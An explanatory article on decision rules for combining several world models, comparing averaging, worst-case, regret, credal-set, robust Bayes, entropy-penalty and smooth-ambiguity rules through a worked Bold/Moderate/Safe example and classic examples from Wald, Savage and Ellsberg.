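# Combining many hypotheses by taking the worst case across them

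## What does it mean to combine several models of the world?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its actions depend on facts it does not know. Such an agent often has several models of the world that disagree. A fishery manager, for example, may have three models of the same fish stock that forecast different effects from a given quota, but must set one quota. Combining the models means using their forecasts to make a single choice. One method is to average the forecasts, weighting each model by its probability. A more cautious method is to judge each option by the model in which it does worst. The two methods can lead to different choices. Statisticians and economists have argued over them since the middle of the twentieth century, and the dispute has returned in machine learning, where a system must often act on models fitted to too little data.

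### Actions, hypotheses, payoffs and weights

The agent starts with a list of actions and a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis, or world model, is a model of the world complete enough to give every action an expected payoff, which is the average result of that action if the model is true. Payoffs are in units of utility, a scale that already accounts for any dislike of gambling, so an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth as much to the agent as a sure 50. The agent may also give each hypothesis a weight, which is its probability. Prior weights are those before a piece of evidence arrives, and posterior weights are those after it.

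Take an agent with three actions and three hypotheses, M1, M2 and M3:

| Action | M1 (weight 0.6) | M2 (weight 0.3) | M3 (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 80 | −50 |
| Moderate | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| Safe | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Bold is the best action if M1 or M2 is true and a bad mistake if M3 is true. Safe brings 30 whichever model is true. The agent thinks M3 is unlikely but has not ruled it out.

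### Averaging over the hypotheses

Write U(a, h) for the payoff of action a under hypothesis h, and w(h) for the weight of h. The mixture rule gives each action its weighted average payoff, and the agent takes the action with the highest average:

Mix(a) = sum over all h of w(h) × U(a, h)

- Bold: 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × (−50) = 79
- Moderate: 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 20 = 54.5
- Safe: 30

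The agent therefore picks Bold by a wide margin. The possible loss of 50 has a weight of 0.1, so it takes only 5 points off the total.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on evidence. It multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observations, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to one. The statistician Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, sets out this calculation for two hypotheses, and it works the same way for three. Suppose the agent sees something that had a probability of 0.1 under M1, 0.1 under M2 and 0.9 under M3. The products are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, so the posterior weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The averages are now about 21.7 for Bold, 39.2 for Moderate and 30 for Safe, and the agent switches to Moderate. More observations of the same kind would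 eventually make it switch to Safe.

### Judging by the lowest payoff

The worst-case rule scores each action by its lowest expected payoff across the hypotheses, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

Worst(a) = minimum over all h of U(a, h)

The scores are −50 for Bold, 20 for Moderate and 30 for Safe, so the agent picks Safe. The rule is also called maximin (maximize the minimum) or the infimum (greatest lower bound), which for a finite list is the smallest entry. The table lists gains, but Wald worked with losses, so his version is called minimax, which means choosing the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. He thought minimax was generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

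The formula doesn't use the weights, so M3 determines the choice at a weight of 0.1 and would still do so at 0.5 or one in a million. The surprising observation that moved the mixture rule from Bold to Moderate doesn't change the worst-case choice, because it eliminates none of the three hypotheses.

Ignoring the weights can lower the agent's payoff. If M1 is true, the agent who picked Safe receives 30 instead of the 100 that Bold would have brought. Had the agent left M3 off the list, the lowest payoffs would have been 80, 55 and 30, and the worst-case rule would have led to Bold. The loss of 70 points is an example of over-conservatism, which is payoff lost in the true world by guarding against false hypotheses. A low payoff alone does not show that a choice was over-conservative. If M3 is true, Safe was the best choice available, and the agent who averaged is 80 points worse off.

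In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) gives an example in which a worst-case rule remains too conservative even when a nearly perfect test is available. A person owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. The lowest payoffs are −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so the person replaces it. Suppose the person is then offered a free test that is right 99 times in 100, and considers using the ladder only if it passes. If the ladder is defective, the expected payoff of this plan is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. That is slightly worse than −1, so the person ignores the test and still replaces the ladder. A better test does not help unless it is perfect. Savage thought this absurd, and concluded that a worst-case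 rule applied to payoffs was untenable for statistics.

### Judging by the greatest regret

Savage's remedy was to keep the worst case but to measure something else. The regret of an action under a hypothesis is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available under that same hypothesis:

Regret(a, h) = (maximum over all actions b of U(b, h)) − U(a, h)

Savage himself called this quantity "loss", because he found "regret" too charged with emotion, but "regret" is the word that stuck. Under minimax regret the agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoffs in the table are 100 under M1, 80 under M2 and 30 under M3, which gives:

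| Action | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Regret under M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Moderate | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Safe | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

The agent picks Moderate. The same numbers have now led to three different actions, two of them under rules called "worst case". Anyone who plans for the worst case has to specify whether that means the lowest payoff or the largest missed opportunity (regret). The two versions agree when the best available payoff is the same under every hypothesis. According to Savage, Wald considered such problems typical, and Savage thought for a time that the regret version was Wald's idea, until Wald denied it.

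If the agent may randomize, as Savage allowed, it can reduce its largest expected regret slightly, to about 29, by taking Moderate with probability 8/11 and Bold with probability 3/11. Randomizing does not help under the payoff version, because no action brings more than 30 if M3 is true.

Minimax regret works well in the ladder example. Replacing the ladder untested has a regret of 2 if it was sound, while testing it first has an expected regret of at most 0.09, so the person tests it. It is less clear that minimax regret works well in general. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani argued in 1992 that it suffers from the same flaw.

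Minimax regret also has faults, as Savage acknowledged. Like the payoff version, it does not use weights. He imagined someone in the 1950s being offered an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, one should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone at the time would have thought it a poor one.

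Savage credits Herman Chernoff with a further objection to the regret rule, that its choice can depend on actions the agent rejects. Suppose we add to the table a fourth action, Reckless, with payoffs of 160, 0 and −200. Its average is 76, its lowest payoff is −200 and its largest regret is 230, so the agent rejects it under all three rules. But Reckless raises the best payoff under M1 to 160. The largest regret of Moderate therefore rises to 100 and that of Safe to 130, while Bold's stays at 80, so the agent switches from Moderate to Bold under the regret rule. Savage compared this to a customer who asks for duck instead of chicken on seeing that the butcher has geese. He did not think the objection fatal, because he regarded the rule as only a rule of thumb. Under the mixture rule and the payoff version of the worst case, a rejected action does not affect how the others rank.

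### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

An agent that can write down the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 may still decline to use them. The usual reason given goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from uncertainty that numerical probabilities cannot represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, is thus uncertainty that the agent does not express as a single probability.

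For decades it was hard to tell whether the distinction affected behaviour. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* proposed a test. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Would you rather win a prize if the ball is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win if it is either red or yellow, or if it is either black or yellow?

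Many people choose red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second. Each choice seems sensible because it is the bet with known odds. Yet no single probability distribution fits both choices, whatever the size of the prize. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets.

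Putting weights on the sixty-one possible compositions of the urn and averaging over them does not resolve the contradiction, because the average is again a single probability for black. If the weights are symmetrical, reflecting ignorance of the composition, that probability is one third, the same as for red, and the agent should be indifferent within both pairs. Averaging loses the information that only red's probability comes from counting balls.

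A set of distributions keeps that difference. Ellsberg describes what a person knows about the urn as all the distributions in which red has probability 1/3, one of the other colours has x and the remaining colour has 2/3 − x, for any x from 0 to 2/3. With a prize worth 6 units, the expected payoffs over this set are:

| The bet wins on | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
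| Red | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 4 |
| Red or yellow | 2 | 6 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 |

An agent who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff follows the common pattern, preferring red (2) to black (0) and "black or yellow" (4) to "red or yellow" (2). The width of each range shows how much the agent does not know, which a single distribution cannot represent.

The agent's preferences depend on whether it takes the worst case over colours or over compositions of the urn. If the three colours are the hypotheses, every bet can pay nothing, so all four have the same lowest payoff and the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. Minimax regret does no better. As Ellsberg points out, the second pair of bets has exactly the same regrets as the first, because a yellow ball pays both bets in a pair equally. An agent who goes by regret therefore cannot prefer red in the first pair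 and black or yellow in the second. That pattern appears only when the agent takes the worst case over possible compositions of the urn, such as M1, M2 and M3, each with its own expected payoffs.

It is unclear how much the urn shows about people. Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, though he found that many respondents, including Savage, stood by their choices after he explained the conflict with Savage's axioms. Many also still bet on red over yellow with one red ball removed, so they were not just breaking ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experiments have repeatedly found the pattern, though far from everyone shows it, and some experiments suggest that it is rarer than most writers assume. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people distrust the urn because a stranger who offers a bet outside the laboratory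 may well have rigged it. If they are right, the choices are poor evidence that people hold sets of probabilities. Even then, a set of distributions can represent a state of knowledge that a single distribution cannot.

### Where the rules came from

Wald proposed minimizing the maximum risk in 1939 and built the idea into a general theory of statistics in his 1950 book. According to Savage, Wald defended the rule only by saying that it might appeal to some. Savage published the regret version in 1951. He later lost faith in both versions, and his preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency.

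Sets of probabilities have a separate history, largely in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces to John Maynard Keynes. He argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. From 1974 onwards the philosopher Isaac Levi represented a state of belief by a convex set of probability functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. He thought that an agent torn between two opinions should not rule out possible compromises in advance. Levi also insisted that an agent who refuses to name a number may have judged that the evidence does not support one, rather than failed at introspection. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed such ideas into a full theory of statistics and did much to give the field its name.

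The economists Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler combined the two approaches in 1989. In their model, the agent has a closed, convex set of distributions (a credal set, in Levi's term) and scores each action by its lowest expected utility over that set. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule, and that the preferences determine the set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all actions. Both simpler rules are special cases, as the example with M1, M2 and M3 shows. If the set contains only the weighting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent averages and picks Bold. If it contains every possible weighting, the lowest average for each action is its lowest payoff in the table, and the agent picks Safe.

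## What lies between the average and the worst case?

Most agents can neither give each model an exact weight nor treat every weighting as possible. Suppose an agent is sure that M1 is twice as probable as M2, but can say of M3 only that its weight, p, lies between 0.05 and 0.5. M1 then has a weight of 2/3 × (1 − p) and M2 a weight of 1/3 × (1 − p), so the expected payoffs are:

- Bold: 93.3 − 143.3p
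- Moderate: 58.3 − 38.3p
- Safe: 30

### Credal sets and lower expectations

The weightings that the agent allows form a credal set. Such a set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, here p = 0.05 and p = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability distribution and the agent's belief is the state of opinion of the whole committee. The lower expectation of an action is its smallest expected payoff over the set, and the upper expectation is its largest:

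| Action | Lower expectation (p = 0.5) | Upper expectation (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 21.7 | 86.2 |
| Moderate | 39.2 | 56.4 |
| Safe | 30 | 30 |

An agent that takes the worst case over this set picks Moderate, unlike an agent that uses the mixture rule or the worst case over single models. Only the upper limit on p affects the choice, because Bold and Moderate both lose value as p rises. Bold and Moderate tie at p = 1/3, and Moderate and Safe tie at about 0.74, so the agent picks Bold if the upper limit is below 1/3 and Safe if it is above about 0.74.

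Lower expectations can also be interpreted as betting prices. The agent would pay at most 21.7 for the prospect of Bold's payoffs and would sell that prospect for no less than 86.2. At prices in between, it would neither buy nor sell. Bruno de Finetti, who derived the laws of probability from betting behaviour, had assumed a single fair price at which a person would do either. The envelope theorem does not need that assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it states that a person's highest buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations over some set of distributions. Coherence requires, for example, that a person pay at least as much for two gambles together as the sum of what they would pay for each. The betting argument for sets of probabilities is therefore much like the one for single probabilities, except that a full list of fair prices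 determines one distribution, while several different sets can produce the same buying prices.

An action's worst case over a set of distributions equals its worst case over the set's convex hull, which consists of the members and all their weighted averages. This is because expected payoff is linear in the weights. Halfway between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, for instance, Bold's expected payoff is 53.9, halfway between 86.2 and 21.7. A weighted average of two distributions can never give an action a lower expected payoff than both of them do, so adding these averages to the set doesn't change the minimum. Calculating the worst case over every weighting of M1, M2 and M3 therefore requires checking only those three.

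The agent therefore needs to check only the corners of the set, even when it contains infinitely many distributions. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, used this fact to train neural networks. They start with a few candidate priors over a network's parameters and a few candidate models of how the data arise, and train one Bayesian network for each pair. This finite collection also represents every weighted average of its members. They report better results than an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting vehicle motion and in modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, but the method needs more computation than a single network.

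### Robust Bayes

Statisticians reached similar methods because they worried about the choice of prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's view that an answer is good only if it is close to what any reasonable prior and model of the data would give. The analyst chooses a class of priors, applies Bayes' rule to each, and reports the range of answers.

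For the three models, such a report would include the ranges in the table above and the point where the best action changes from Bold to Moderate, p = 1/3. If the analyst could narrow p to between 0.05 and 0.25, Bold would be best whatever the exact value of p.

The same doubt about a prior matters much more when the data conflict with it. *Range of the posterior probability of an interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) starts from one prior and lets a tenth of its weight go elsewhere, provided the result keeps a single peak in the same place. In one example, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with known measurement error, and the starting prior is centred on 100. The probability that the child's true score exceeds 100 ranges only from 0.89 to 0.91. In another example, the prior for an unknown quantity is centred on zero. When the observation is 1, the probability that the quantity lies in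 the 95 per cent interval computed from the starting prior ranges from 0.945 to 0.951. When the observation is 3, which is less expected under the prior, it ranges from 0.861 to 0.963.

The class of priors also has to be neither too wide nor too narrow. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) found that robustness and learning are to some degree opposed. If the analyst tightly restricts how much the models in the class may differ in the probability they give to the data, the answer is stable but the analyst learns nothing from the data. As the analyst relaxes that restriction, learning becomes possible, but the answers become brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change them greatly.

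To get from a range to a decision, the analyst can choose the action with the highest lower expectation over the class. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-maximin, after the Greek letter they use for the class of priors, or Gamma-minimax when they count losses. It led to Moderate above, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the same rule from conditions on preferences. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* reproduces a passage from Peter Huber's 1981 book *Robust Statistics* arguing that some such step is unavoidable. Huber reasoned that if robustness means that small errors in the assumptions do little damage, one has to measure the greatest damage they could do, and the most robust procedure is the one that minimizes it. His argument supports taking the worst case over small errors, but not over everything conceivable.

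### Trusting the prior up to a point

The class of priors that robust Bayesians have used most often needs only one number besides the original prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each member of the class as

(1 − ε) × original prior + ε × contamination

where ε (epsilon) is the amount of error in the original prior that the analyst thinks possible. If the contamination may be any distribution at all, the worst case puts the whole share ε on the hypothesis in which the action does worst. The lower expectation is then

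Score(a) = (1 − ε) × Mix(a) + ε × Worst(a)

With the original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 79 − 129ε for Bold, 54.5 − 34.5ε for Moderate and 30 for Safe. The agent picks Bold if ε is below about 0.26, Moderate between about 0.26 and 0.71, and Safe above that. These limits agree with the earlier ones for p. M3's weight can reach 1/3 when ε is 0.26, and 0.74 when ε is 0.71.

The derivation shows that averaging an action's mean and minimum gives its worst case over a definite set of distributions, so the average is not an arbitrary compromise between two rules. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes, such as those in which the contamination must be symmetrical with a single peak. These classes exclude the most artificial priors, which narrows the ranges.

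Nearly the same formula can express caution instead of doubt. Bickel (2012), in *Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference*, multiplies the worst case over a set of plausible distributions by a number called caution, then adds the average under one working distribution multiplied by one minus that number. The result is again a worst case, but over a smaller set of distributions closer to the working one. If the plausible range for p is 0.05 to 0.5 and the working value is 0.1, an agent with caution of 1 picks Moderate, as before, but an agent with caution below about 0.58 picks Bold. Two agents can thus agree completely about the evidence on M3 and still choose differently. Bickel also recalls Ellsberg's point that a cautious person need not believe the worst will happen.

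### Averaging over the worst part of the weight

Another compromise is to average over only the worst cases, which risk managers in finance call conditional value at risk. The agent chooses a share of the total weight, say 20 per cent, ranks the hypotheses from worst to best for the action in question, and averages over the worst 20 per cent.

When the share is 20 per cent, half of it comes from M3 and half from M2. Bold scores −50 under M3 and 80 under M2, which average 15. Moderate scores 20 and 55, which average 37.5. Safe still scores 30, so the agent picks Moderate. As the share falls, the agent switches from Bold to Moderate at 38 per cent and from Moderate to Safe at 14 per cent. The rule is the plain average at 100 per cent and the plain worst case at 10 per cent or less, where only M3 is left.

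The average over the worst fifth is also a worst case over a credal set, because it equals the lowest expected payoff over all weightings that give no hypothesis more than five times its original weight. M3's weight can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. If its original weight were one in a million, the limit would be five in a million, and M3 could have almost no influence. Epsilon-contamination would still give M3 at least the full share ε, however small its original weight. An agent has reason to prefer the average over the worst part if it trusts its ranking of remote possibilities, and contamination if it fears it has badly underestimated one of them.

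### Penalizing distance from the original weights

With a credal set, a weighting just inside the boundary counts fully and one just outside is ignored. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced this cutoff with a penalty that grows with distance. They took the idea from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even if the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) describes a decision maker who has one approximating model and fears that the data come from a statistical disturbance of it.

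Applied to the weights w of several hypotheses, the method lets an imagined opponent choose any other weights v, but adds a charge for the change:

Score(a) = minimum over v of [sum over h of v(h) × U(a, h) + θ × D(v, w)]

D(v, w) = sum over h of v(h) × ln(v(h) / w(h))

D is the relative entropy, which is zero when v equals w and grows as the two move apart. The parameter θ (theta) sets the price of each unit. A textbook page, *entropy penalization*, gives the solution. The opponent's best choice multiplies each original weight by exp(−U(a, h)/θ) and rescales the results to add up to one, so hypotheses in which the action does badly gain weight exponentially. The score then simplifies to

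Score(a) = −θ × ln(sum over h of w(h) × exp(−U(a, h)/θ))

At θ = 20, the scores are about −4 for Bold, 49 for Moderate and 30 for Safe, so the agent picks Moderate. The opponent's penalty for moving all the weight to M3 would be 20 × ln 10, or about 46 points. Against Bold, that move would lower the average from 79 to −50, which outweighs the penalty, and the opponent's best choice gives M3 a weight of 0.99. Against Moderate, the opponent could lower the average by at most 34.5 points, so it stops at a weight of 0.43. The agent switches to Bold when θ rises above about 63, and to Safe when θ falls below about 4.3.

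The worst-case weighting thus depends on how much could be lost by taking the action. With a fixed credal set, the limits are the same for every action. Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) compare a constraint version, in which the agent fixes a maximum relative entropy and takes the worst case within it, with a multiplier version, in which the agent fixes θ.

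An agent may distrust the weights its prior gives to the models on its list, or it may suspect that every model on the list is somewhat wrong. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* treats these as separate worries. The calculation above addresses only the first, because shifting weight among M1, M2 and M3 gives no protection if the truth is worse than all three.

### Smooth ambiguity

The rules so far take a minimum somewhere. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, avoid it by averaging twice. The agent first finds the expected payoff of an action under each hypothesis. It then passes each result through an increasing function φ (phi), and averages the transformed values using its weights:

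Score(a) = sum over h of w(h) × φ(U(a, h))

If φ is a straight line, the agent follows the mixture rule. If φ bends downwards, so that each extra unit of expected payoff counts for less than the one before, the agent dislikes actions whose payoffs vary between hypotheses.

Ellsberg's urn shows the difference this makes. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units and the agent gives equal weight to an urn with sixty black balls and an urn with sixty yellow ones. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 2 in either urn. A bet on black has an expected payoff of 4 in the first urn and 0 in the second, so the plain averages tie at 2. If φ is the square root, however, red scores 1.41 and black scores only 1. In the second pair, "black or yellow" scores 2 and "red or yellow" about 1.93. The agent therefore makes both common choices while holding an ordinary probability distribution over the urn's contents.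 Plain averaging failed earlier because it merged the two layers of uncertainty before the agent's dislike of ambiguity could affect the result.

For the three models, let φ be the square root of the payoff plus 50. Converted back into payoffs, the scores are about 66 for Bold, 54 for Moderate and 30 for Safe, so this mildly averse agent still picks Bold. A more sharply curved φ, −exp(−payoff/20), ranks the actions exactly as the Hansen-Sargent penalty does at θ = 20, because the penalty score is a rescaling of the same average. An agent that fears its weights are wrong can therefore behave the same way as one that accepts its weights but dislikes variation between models.

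Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of belief from attitude as the main attraction of the model. The weights represent the agent's beliefs, φ represents its attitude to ambiguity, and either can change without the other. In the worst case over a credal set the two are harder to tell apart, since a wide set may reflect poor evidence or the agent's aversion to ambiguity. However, the smooth model requires the agent to supply weights over the hypotheses, which many users of credal sets say they cannot do. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give conditions on preferences that lead to the smooth model when the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Ellsberg's urn would qualify if one could draw from it repeatedly, replacing the ball each time.

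### Who sets the parameter

Each rule leads to all three actions as its parameter changes:

| Rule | Parameter | Bold | Moderate | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a range for M3's weight | Upper limit of the range | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.74 | Above 0.74 |
| Epsilon-contamination | ε | Below 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.71 | Above 0.71 |
| Average over the worst part | Share of weight | Above 38% | 14% to 38% | Below 14% |
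| Exponential penalty | θ | Above 63 | 4.3 to 63 | Below 4.3 |

The choice of parameter thus matters at least as much as the choice of rule, and who should make it depends on the parameter. The upper limit on M3's weight and the value of ε are claims about evidence, so whoever can judge the models and the prior should set them. For the fishery manager, that would be the scientists who built the forecasts. Caution in Bickel's sense, the share of weight and the bend in φ describe how much protection someone wants. Fisheries science can't settle those, and the people who would bear the losses have the better claim to decide them.

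θ is harder to assign, partly because its unit is the unit of payoff. If the agent measured payoffs on a scale on which Bold's 100 became 25, and everything else shrank in proportion, θ = 20 would lead to Bold instead of Moderate. The other three parameters in the table don't depend on the scale. One way to discipline the choice is to use data. Kasa, following Hansen and Sargent, limits the relative entropy so that agents guard only against models that could plausibly have generated what they have observed. The limit then tightens or loosens with the evidence instead of with the agent's mood, though someone still has to decide how implausible is implausible enough. The same question arises if the agent drops hypotheses of low posterior weight before taking the worst case.

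### Rules that leave several actions open

All the rules above score each action with one number, so they return a single choice unless actions tie. Some writers think a set of probabilities doesn't justify a single choice, and prefer to eliminate the bad actions and leave the rest open. An action is E-admissible if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the credal set. It is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

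When p is between 0.05 and 0.5, Bold is best for p below 1/3 and Moderate is best for p above it, so both are E-admissible. Safe is never best, and Moderate beats it at every p in this range, so both tests eliminate Safe and keep Bold and Moderate. Gamma-maximin selects only Moderate.

Gamma-maximin can select an action that is not E-admissible. In an example from *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007), a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent chooses among six bets. One pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. Gamma-maximin selects the sure 2.35, because the expected payoff of every other bet falls below 2.35 at some probability in the range. The sure bet is not E-admissible, because at every probability at least one of the first two bets has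 an expected payoff of 2.4 or more. It is still maximal, because no other bet beats it at every probability.

Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility here. An agent that takes the tails bet with probability 1/5 and the 3-or-2 bet with probability 4/5 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the sure bet's 2.35. If the agent may randomize, E-admissibility and maximality coincide, and Gamma-maximin would reject the sure bet too. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues add that comparing actions in pairs, as maximality does, can still fail to identify the E-admissible ones when the set of distributions is not closed.

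Adding mixtures of the distributions in a credal set can also change which options are E-admissible, but it does not change the worst-case choice. Suppose the agent thinks that p is either 0.05 or 0.9. Bold is best at 0.05 and Safe is best at 0.9, so Moderate is not E-admissible. If the agent also allows the values in between, Moderate becomes E-admissible, because it is best when p is between 1/3 and 0.74. The worst-case choice is Safe in both cases. Whether a credal set should be convex therefore matters in practice for an agent that uses E-admissibility, but not for one that uses only lower expectations.

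The list of surviving actions can be long. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) asked how many animals customs should test in an imported herd of 250. In their example, an undetected infection costs 10 million units, destroying the herd costs 100,000, and the cost of testing rises steeply with the number tested. A Bayesian analysis recommended 2, 3, 6 or 10 tests, depending on which of four priors they used. If the chance that any one animal is infected can be anything from zero to about 0.0015, every number from 1 to 10 is maximal, and the worst-case choice is 10. The list rules out testing 20 animals but doesn't help an official choose between 1 and 10. It gets shorter as knowledge improves, and with an upper limit of about 0.0002 only 1 and 2 remain. Troffaes counts this as an advantage over Gamma-maximin, which usually returns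 one action even under complete ignorance and so does not show how little supports it.

Leaving actions open causes trouble when choices come in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Adam Elga. Someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected payoff anywhere from −10 to 15, so the agent may refuse either of them. But an agent that refuses both passes up the guaranteed gain of 5 from accepting both. Elga concluded that rational agents should have exact probabilities. Critics pointed out that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted the correction. Others, including Bradley and Steele, think that a rule may reasonably permit both refusals, since it does not require them.

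## What does each rule guarantee, and why would anyone choose the worst case?

The worst-case rule gives the agent the highest floor on its expected payoff, and the mixture rule gives it the highest average. An action's worst-case score is its lowest expected payoff under any hypothesis on the list, so if the true hypothesis is on the list, the action's expected payoff can't fall below that score. In the table, Safe has the highest floor, at 30.

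The floor applies to expected payoffs, so bad luck can still push an actual result below it. The floor also depends on the set over which the agent took the minimum. When the agent allowed M3 a weight between 0.05 and 0.5, Moderate scored 39.2, but it brings only 20 if M3 is true. The 39.2 is a floor on Moderate's average over many such problems, as long as the proportions of problems in which M1, M2 and M3 are true match some weighting in the set.

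Under the agent's own weights, no other rule has a higher average payoff than the mixture rule, but this guarantee depends on the weights being accurate. Across 100 separate problems like the one in the table, Bold yields a total of 7,900 if each model is true as often as its weight implies. If M3 is instead true in 60 of the problems, M2 in 30 and M1 in 10, Bold yields only 400, while Safe yields 3,000 in both cases.

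### What the mixture guarantees in prediction

For forecasts, the mixture has a stronger guarantee, which holds for every sequence of data and not just on average. Forecasters often measure error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Write h(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives to the data x, and t for the true hypothesis. Then

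Mixture(x) = sum over all h of w(h) × h(x) ≥ w(t) × t(x)

−log Mixture(x) ≤ −log t(x) + log(1/w(t))

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second takes minus the logarithm of both sides. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out, the excess loss therefore never exceeds a constant. With natural logarithms and the usual weights, that constant is 0.51 if M1 is true, 1.20 if M2 is true and 2.30 if M3 is true. These constants limit the total over the whole sequence, so after a thousand observations the excess averages at most 0.0023 per observation, even if M3 is true. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million, the total excess would be at most 13.8. A forecaster who wanted the lowest limit in the worst case would weight the three hypotheses equally, which caps the excess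 at 1.10 whichever is true.

Good forecasts do not always lead to good decisions. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the result to decisions with bounded losses, but assumes that the decisions do not affect the environment. That assumption suits a weather forecaster better than a fishery manager, whose quota changes the fish stock.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, study an agent whose actions do affect what happens. It learns by Bayes' rule, and is more likely to hand control to a human mentor the more it expects to learn from doing so. They prove that it learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. All their performance results require the true environment to have positive prior weight. Meeting that condition takes a class of hypotheses so large that nobody could run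 the agent, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

Both guarantees fail if the true model is missing from the list. If the true model is some M4 under which Safe yields −100, the floor of 30 does not apply. The inequality for log loss still holds when t is the best forecaster on the list, but that forecaster may predict poorly.

### The minimax theorem

An agent that takes the worst case seems to have given up on probability, yet its choice often coincides with that of a Bayesian who has particular weights. Consider a smaller problem:

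| Action | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 |

A has a floor of 0 and B has a floor of 20. If the agent takes A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected payoff is 20 + 80q under H1 and 60 − 60q under H2. The first rises with q and the second falls, so the lower of the two is greatest where they are equal, at q = 2/7. The agent then expects about 42.9 under either hypothesis, more than twice B's floor.

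A Bayesian who gives H1 a weight of v expects an average payoff of 100v from A and 60 − 40v from B, and chooses the action with the higher average. At v = 1/4 the better action is B, and at v = 1/2 it is A, both with an average of 50. The weighting that makes the best achievable average as low as possible is called the least favourable prior. Here it is v = 3/7, where the two actions tie and the average is again 42.9.

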